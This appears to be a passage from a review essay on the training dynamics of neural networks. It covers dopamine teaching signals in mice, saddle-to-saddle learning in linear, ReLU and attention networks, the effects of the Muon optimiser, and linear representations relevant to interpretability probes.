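Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed mice from their first day on a task until they were skilled at it. Armin Lak's laboratory at Oxford and Saxe's collaborated on the study (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025). A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its forepaws to bring the pattern to the centre. A correct choice earned a drop of water. On some trials no pattern appeared, and either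 choice had a 50% chance of being rewarded. The researchers kept the task the same from the first day, so any change in strategy came from the mouse.

Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. At first the mice ignored the pattern, and many developed a preference for one side. Later some learned to respond to both patterns, while others relied on only one. For example, a mouse might turn the wheel to the right when it saw the right-hand pattern and to the left whenever it did not. This works well because every ordinary trial has exactly one pattern. A mouse's early preference predicted its strategy weeks later. Mice that first favoured the right tended to learn about the right-hand pattern.

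The researchers also measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control actions. A standard theory holds that this chemical messenger signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Early in training, dopamine rose mainly when the mice received water. Later it rose when they saw a pattern they had learned to use, and the response to water after that pattern shrank. In one-sided mice, the unused pattern produced little response, even when they chose just as accurately on trials with that pattern. If the error signal were based on everything that predicted reward, the unused pattern would have produced a larger response.

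Liebana and colleagues then used light to control dopamine release. They suppressed it throughout training in five mice, which stayed near 50% accuracy. In a separate experiment, they triggered dopamine release after wrong choices in trained mice that had learned to use the pattern on only one side. This made the mice less accurate only when that pattern was present. Extra water after wrong choices changed their behaviour more widely, with the largest effect on the side they had not learned to use. This difference is direct evidence that the dopamine signal has a narrower effect than reward, but the groups were small. The stimulation experiment included five mice according to the results section, but seven according to the methods section.

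### A deep network for the mice

To explain the results, the researchers built a small network with two layers of weights. It has one input for each pattern and a constant input for everything that stays the same between trials. It predicts the reward for turning left or right. The first layer learns from the error of the whole prediction. In the second layer, the weights from the patterns and those from the constant input learn from separate errors. The error for the patterns corresponds to the measured dopamine signal.

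The network's weights all start close to zero, and during training it passes near a series of saddle points, where learning slows down. If turning right happens to bring more reward early on, the constant input becomes linked to that choice, which biases the network toward the right. Because it now mostly turns right, it learns that this choice is rewarded when the right-hand pattern appears. Its combined prediction of reward then becomes too high when that pattern appears, and correcting the error weakens the general bias toward the right. The network begins to turn left when the right-hand pattern is absent. It now chooses accurately but relies on only the right-hand pattern, and it may stay near this saddle point for a long time before it learns to use the left-hand one.

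A version of the model with only one layer of trainable weights lacks the one-sided saddle points. It produced balanced strategies and no initial plateau in accuracy, so depth matters here for much the same reason as in the deep linear network. The ten mice that did not learn behaved like simulated networks that stayed near the early saddle points.

A fully connected deep network could not reproduce the data. The model worked when each pattern had its own hidden unit. It also worked when the connections for the patterns were complete but separate from those for the constant input, and no weight could be negative. Liebana and colleagues relate this separation to the anatomy of the brain. However, they designed the model to explain their observations, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. A deep network with a single error signal also fitted the behaviour and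 recordings, and only the experiments that manipulated dopamine and water favoured separate errors.

Long training shifts the strength of the model's associations from the first layer, which represents the cortex, to the second, which represents connections to the striatum. The product of the layers stays the same. The commentary *Dopamine as a teaching signal* connects this shift to the change from goal-directed behaviour to habit. The researchers did not record from the cortex to test this. All the mice were male, and the analysis could track changes in strategy only over hundreds of trials, so it may have missed faster ones.

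Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues, from another laboratory, attribute the differences between individuals to visual responses that one group of dopamine neurons has before training (*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, 2024). Liebana and colleagues found no early dopamine response to the patterns in either part of the striatum that they recorded, and trace the early preferences to chance differences in reward and an initial leaning towards one side. Both explanations could be right if they apply to different neurons or tasks. Saddle points can explain how a small early difference grows into a lasting strategy, but not where the difference comes from.

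## Nonlinear networks and transformers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli warned in 2013 that the close match between their linear solution and a tanh network probably depended on the problem. Saxe, Shagun Sodhani and Sam Lewallen took a first step beyond linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022). They added gates that switch paths through a deep linear network on or off for each input, which makes the whole network nonlinear. They showed that the paths race to reduce the error, and that paths shared by many kinds of input tend to win because they learn fastest.

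Those gates are fixed in advance, whereas an ordinary network has to learn its nonlinear features. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a theory of how it does so in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. The theory extends to the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It addresses *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simpler solutions before more complex ones. Researchers had seen this tendency in many architectures but had not agreed on what "simple" means.

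Zhang and colleagues measure a solution's simplicity by how few units a network needs to produce it. Depending on the architecture, a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small patch of weights that the network applies at every position in an image) or an attention head (a part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text). In a linear network, a simple solution has few modes. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, a simple solution is a function with few kinks.

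### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until it can improve no further, but its error is still above zero. Adding a second unit whose weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged, and the new unit cannot start learning. Its outgoing weights have zero gradient because its activity is zero, and its incoming weights have zero gradient because its outgoing weights are zero. The wider network is therefore stuck at the narrow network's solution. Copying the existing unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies has the same result.

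Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered both constructions in 2000 for fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that they also work for convolutional and attention layers. They add further constructions for linear and ReLU units, and in their simulations, linear and ReLU networks pause at the points these produce. Under mild conditions, the narrow network's best solution is a saddle point of the wider network, because the extra unit makes it possible to lower the error further.

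The second part of the theory concerns the routes between saddles. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and so stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero, and two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. Each of these conditions defines an *invariant manifold*, a set of weights that training cannot leave. On each manifold, the network behaves like one with fewer units.

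If the weights move slightly away from a saddle so that exactly one of these constraints breaks, the network gains one more effective unit. It then follows the new manifold to another resting point, which is also a saddle if the network still has too few effective units for the task. In this *saddle-to-saddle* learning, the error plateaus while the network is near a saddle and drops suddenly as it moves to the next. Zhang and colleagues simulated six kinds of two-layer network on tasks that needed two units, and all six paused at a solution that one unit could express before reaching the full solution.

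The results about resting points and manifolds hold for any training data and for both shallow and deep networks. They show that the routes exist, but random starting weights almost never lie exactly on one. The results don't settle whether training stays close to a route, which depends on the architecture.

### Two causes of plateaus

To answer this question, Zhang and colleagues studied two-layer networks with small starting weights and squared error. They examined two cases in detail and found that the causes of the plateaus differ between the two.

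In the first case, each unit's output is proportional to its incoming weights, as in a linear network. While the weights are near zero, they grow exponentially along each mode at a rate equal to the mode's strength. The two strongest modes in the animals-and-plants example have strengths of 2.6 and 1.7. If the weights along both start at 0.001 and grow at these rates, the weights along the second mode are only about 0.09 when those along the first reach 1. All the hidden units grow, but they align with the same mode, so together they act as one unit. The plateaus depend on the gaps between the modes' strengths, which are determined by the data.

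In the second case, a unit's output depends on products of its own incoming weights. One example is linear attention, a simplified attention layer that omits the softmax, the step that turns a head's scores into proportions. Here growth favours whichever unit is already ahead. In the simplest version, a weight v grows at the rate v², which gives

v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.008. When the first reaches 1, the second is still below 0.04. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have stayed at 80% of the first. One attention head therefore grows while the others stay near zero, and then another grows. The plateaus between these growth periods come from chance differences in the starting weights.

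The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding hidden units to a linear network barely changes its learning curve, while adding heads to linear attention shortens the plateaus, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Making all the modes equally strong removes every plateau except the first from a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in linear attention.

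Zhang and colleagues also found that a network can learn in stages without starting near a saddle. They started a linear network with large weights close to a low-rank manifold. Its error fell exponentially at first, with no plateau, and only later showed plateaus and sudden drops. When they started it near a manifold with exactly as many effective units as the task needed, the error fell exponentially throughout, although the network still learned the low-rank weights typical of rich learning. The shape of the learning curve is therefore a misleading sign of the regime, as it was in the networks that Dominé and colleagues solved.

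The theory also helps explain the 2013 warning. A tanh network is almost linear at first, so it starts by aligning its weights with the strongest mode. But aligned tanh units don't stay aligned as they grow, because doubling a tanh unit's incoming weights does not double its output. No mechanism then leads the network to the next saddle, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not learn from saddle to saddle in general.

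The account of training is less secure than the results about resting points. Zhang and colleagues prove that growth separates in the early phase of the linear case, when the equations are nearly linear, and derive a similar result for the quadratic case with a single output. They extend the argument to later saddles heuristically. For ReLU networks and deep networks, they rely on simulations and earlier studies. They leave open which layers of a transformer would gain units at each stage.

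### Learning an algorithm

The number of units a solution uses measures its complexity, but a simple solution can still fail on inputs unlike those in training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied a network that learned a rule that works far beyond its training data. The network was recurrent, meaning that it reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its hidden activity back into itself at each step. It received a string of zeros and ones and had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even.

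Networks trained only on short strings sometimes gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 items. They could not have done this by memorising the training strings, because almost every long string is new. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the result with a theory of how the hidden representations of different strings affect each other during training. At first the network fits a tree, in which different strings lead to different hidden states. Later, states merge if they require the same answers for every continuation of the string. This task needs only two states, one for odd and one for even, and a network that has only these two and moves between them correctly will work for strings of any length.

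This explains a kind of generalisation that the linear theory cannot address, since no linear network can compute whether a count is odd. However, the task is unusually favourable because a few states are enough to solve it.

### The first plateau in deep networks

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) gives a formula for how long a deep nonlinear network stays on its first plateau, which is part of what the two-layer analysis lacks. The formula applies to smooth units such as tanh and GELU, which is common in transformers. In a linear network, the difference in size between neighbouring layers stays constant. Rawal and DeWeese derived an exact expression for how this difference drifts in a nonlinear network and showed that the drift is negligible near the starting saddle.

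The length of the plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights, rather than on the total number of layers. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the time to escape is proportional to

- 1/Γ for r = 1
- (1/Γ) ln(1/ε) for r = 2
- (1/Γ) ε^−(r−2) for r of 3 or more

Γ measures how strongly the desired output correlates with the inputs. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the predicted wait when two layers start small, but multiplies it by 100 when four layers start small. The total depth affects only the constant factor in the predicted wait.

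The researchers tested the formula on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In one test, they set the unknown constant from a single MNIST condition and used it to predict the escape times for other targets, other starting scales and CIFAR-10. The predictions were close. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between learning curves, because the researchers had not fitted the formula to those conditions.

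Rawal and DeWeese also found that, during the first escape, a network with one output learns all the nonlinear features of its target together, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which a network with one output has only one mode to learn. Any ordering among the nonlinear features must therefore arise after the first escape. The formula does not cover that later period, and it does not apply when the output has no linear correlation with the inputs.

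ReLU units are not smooth, so they need a different analysis. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) examined the direction in which such a network can leave its starting saddle fastest. They prove that in that direction the weights of the later layers are close to rank one, and increasingly so with depth. The first few layers can have a higher rank, and the researchers constructed a data set for which the first layer has rank two. Rank alone is therefore not quite the right measure of simplicity for these networks, and they suggest instead counting the dimensions at the narrowest point through which information must pass. They conjecture that this number rises from one saddle to the next, but their proofs cover only the first escape.

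### When the optimiser changes

All these results assume gradient descent with very small steps. Engineers usually train large models with other *optimisers*, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Adam was the standard choice for years, but many engineers have recently adopted Muon, including the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that Muon removes the strongest-first order of learning.

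Muon treats the proposed change to each weight matrix as a set of modes and gives them all approximately the same strength. Weak patterns in the data then change the weights about as much as strong ones. In a deep linear network trained with a simplified version of Muon, every mode grows at the same speed, without plateaus. The time to finish a mode is proportional to the square root of its strength, which reverses the order of learning. In the animals-and-plants example, the network would finish learning the distinction between canary and salmon first, and the broadest mode would take about 1.6 times as long. In linear attention, the simplified optimiser trains all the heads at once.

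Training with a simplified version of Muon instead of stochastic gradient descent can impair generalisation. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input formats and seven output formats connected through one shared layer, following the design of *The Neural Race Reduction*. They trained networks on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Both methods fitted the training data perfectly, but stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution that also worked for the other 35 pairings, while the simplified Muon memorised the training pairings.

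A small transformer with ordinary softmax attention gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the researchers then tested it on steps of −2. It handled the new step nearly as well as the step of 2 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but performed poorly when trained with the full version of Muon.

Learning the strongest pattern first is sometimes a disadvantage. In another experiment, the researchers added a bright pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that indicated the digit's label. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, the networks trained with Muon did better.

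These experiments are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens in large models. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with plain stochastic gradient descent, which makes a direct comparison difficult. Even so, the results limit how far Saxe's theory applies. A prediction about the order in which a model learns must account for the optimiser as well as the data and architecture.

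### Interpretability and safety

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by finding meaningful features and circuits inside it. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training could establish when the field's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden activity. They argue that it could also explain how a mechanism forms, which they compare to the role of evolution in biology. Braun, Grant and Saxe found that networks can compute the same function with very different representations. This adds to the case for such a theory, because knowing how a network trained narrows down which representations it could have.

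Simon and colleagues connect this to safety because a technology that nobody can describe clearly is difficult to regulate and oversee. So far the safety benefit is a hope, and the practical successes they cite are mostly in engineering, such as choosing training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plateaus might serve as a diagnostic, each one indicating that the network is currently using a solution that a narrower network could express. This would require a proof that their list of resting points is complete, at least under reasonable conditions, which they do not have.

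One objection is that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent and easy to measure, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. To the objection that solvable models are too simple to explain a language model, they concede that a theory of the whole model is a long way off, but expect theories of its parts to be useful sooner. This is reasonable for engineering, where one part can be improved separately, but less reassuring for safety, because a dangerous behaviour may depend on many parts working together. They accept that behaviour also needs study at a higher level, and compare theories of training to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology.

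Sceptics also ask why people should build such a theory if AI will soon understand itself. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved in the research, though this forecast could prove wrong. They also argue that, whoever makes the discoveries, people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, unless they trust the systems to police themselves.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) formalize one of the assumptions of interpretability research. Researchers often use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read a concept from a network's hidden activity. A probe trained in one context works in another only if the concept has a similar direction in both. For example, the direction from circles to squares should be about the same for red shapes as for blue ones. Yang and colleagues call this agreement *abstraction* and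 measure it by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 1 means they are parallel.

They solved the training of a linear network on two concepts, shape and colour. One mode of the data separates squares from circles. Another, the interaction, separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, and makes the direction for shape depend on colour. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape, measured separately for the inputs (ν_x) and the targets (ν_y), abstraction ends at

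α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

For instance, α is about 0.67 when ν_x = 0.4 and ν_y = 0.1. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, abstraction ends at 1.

When shape is the stronger mode overall and abstraction starts low, the network learns shape before the interaction, and abstraction rises above its final value before falling back. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. A probe may therefore transfer between contexts better partway through training than at the end.

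The exact solution assumes a symmetrical data set and an output layer that is always at its optimum. Small image networks that met neither assumption still followed its main trends. Their peak abstraction was lower when the starting weights were larger, and their final abstraction was higher in deeper networks. For very wide two-layer networks, Yang and colleagues prove that two types of nonlinearity, including ReLU, can weaken abstraction but never strengthen it. ReLU also makes the final abstraction depend more on the inputs, so targets without interaction no longer guarantee perfect abstraction.

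This suggested improving probes in existing models by removing the nonlinearity just before the probed layer. The researchers tried this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, using 18 concepts, each of which was translating words from one language to another. Abstraction increased for all 18. The probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the same change improved or preserved the abstraction of shape in every layer.

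The tests on these two models support the result about nonlinearities, but not the equations for how abstraction changes over time, because Yang and colleagues examined the models only after training. They also tested only simple concepts with clear examples, not concepts such as deception, for which safety researchers would most need a probe that works in unfamiliar situations.
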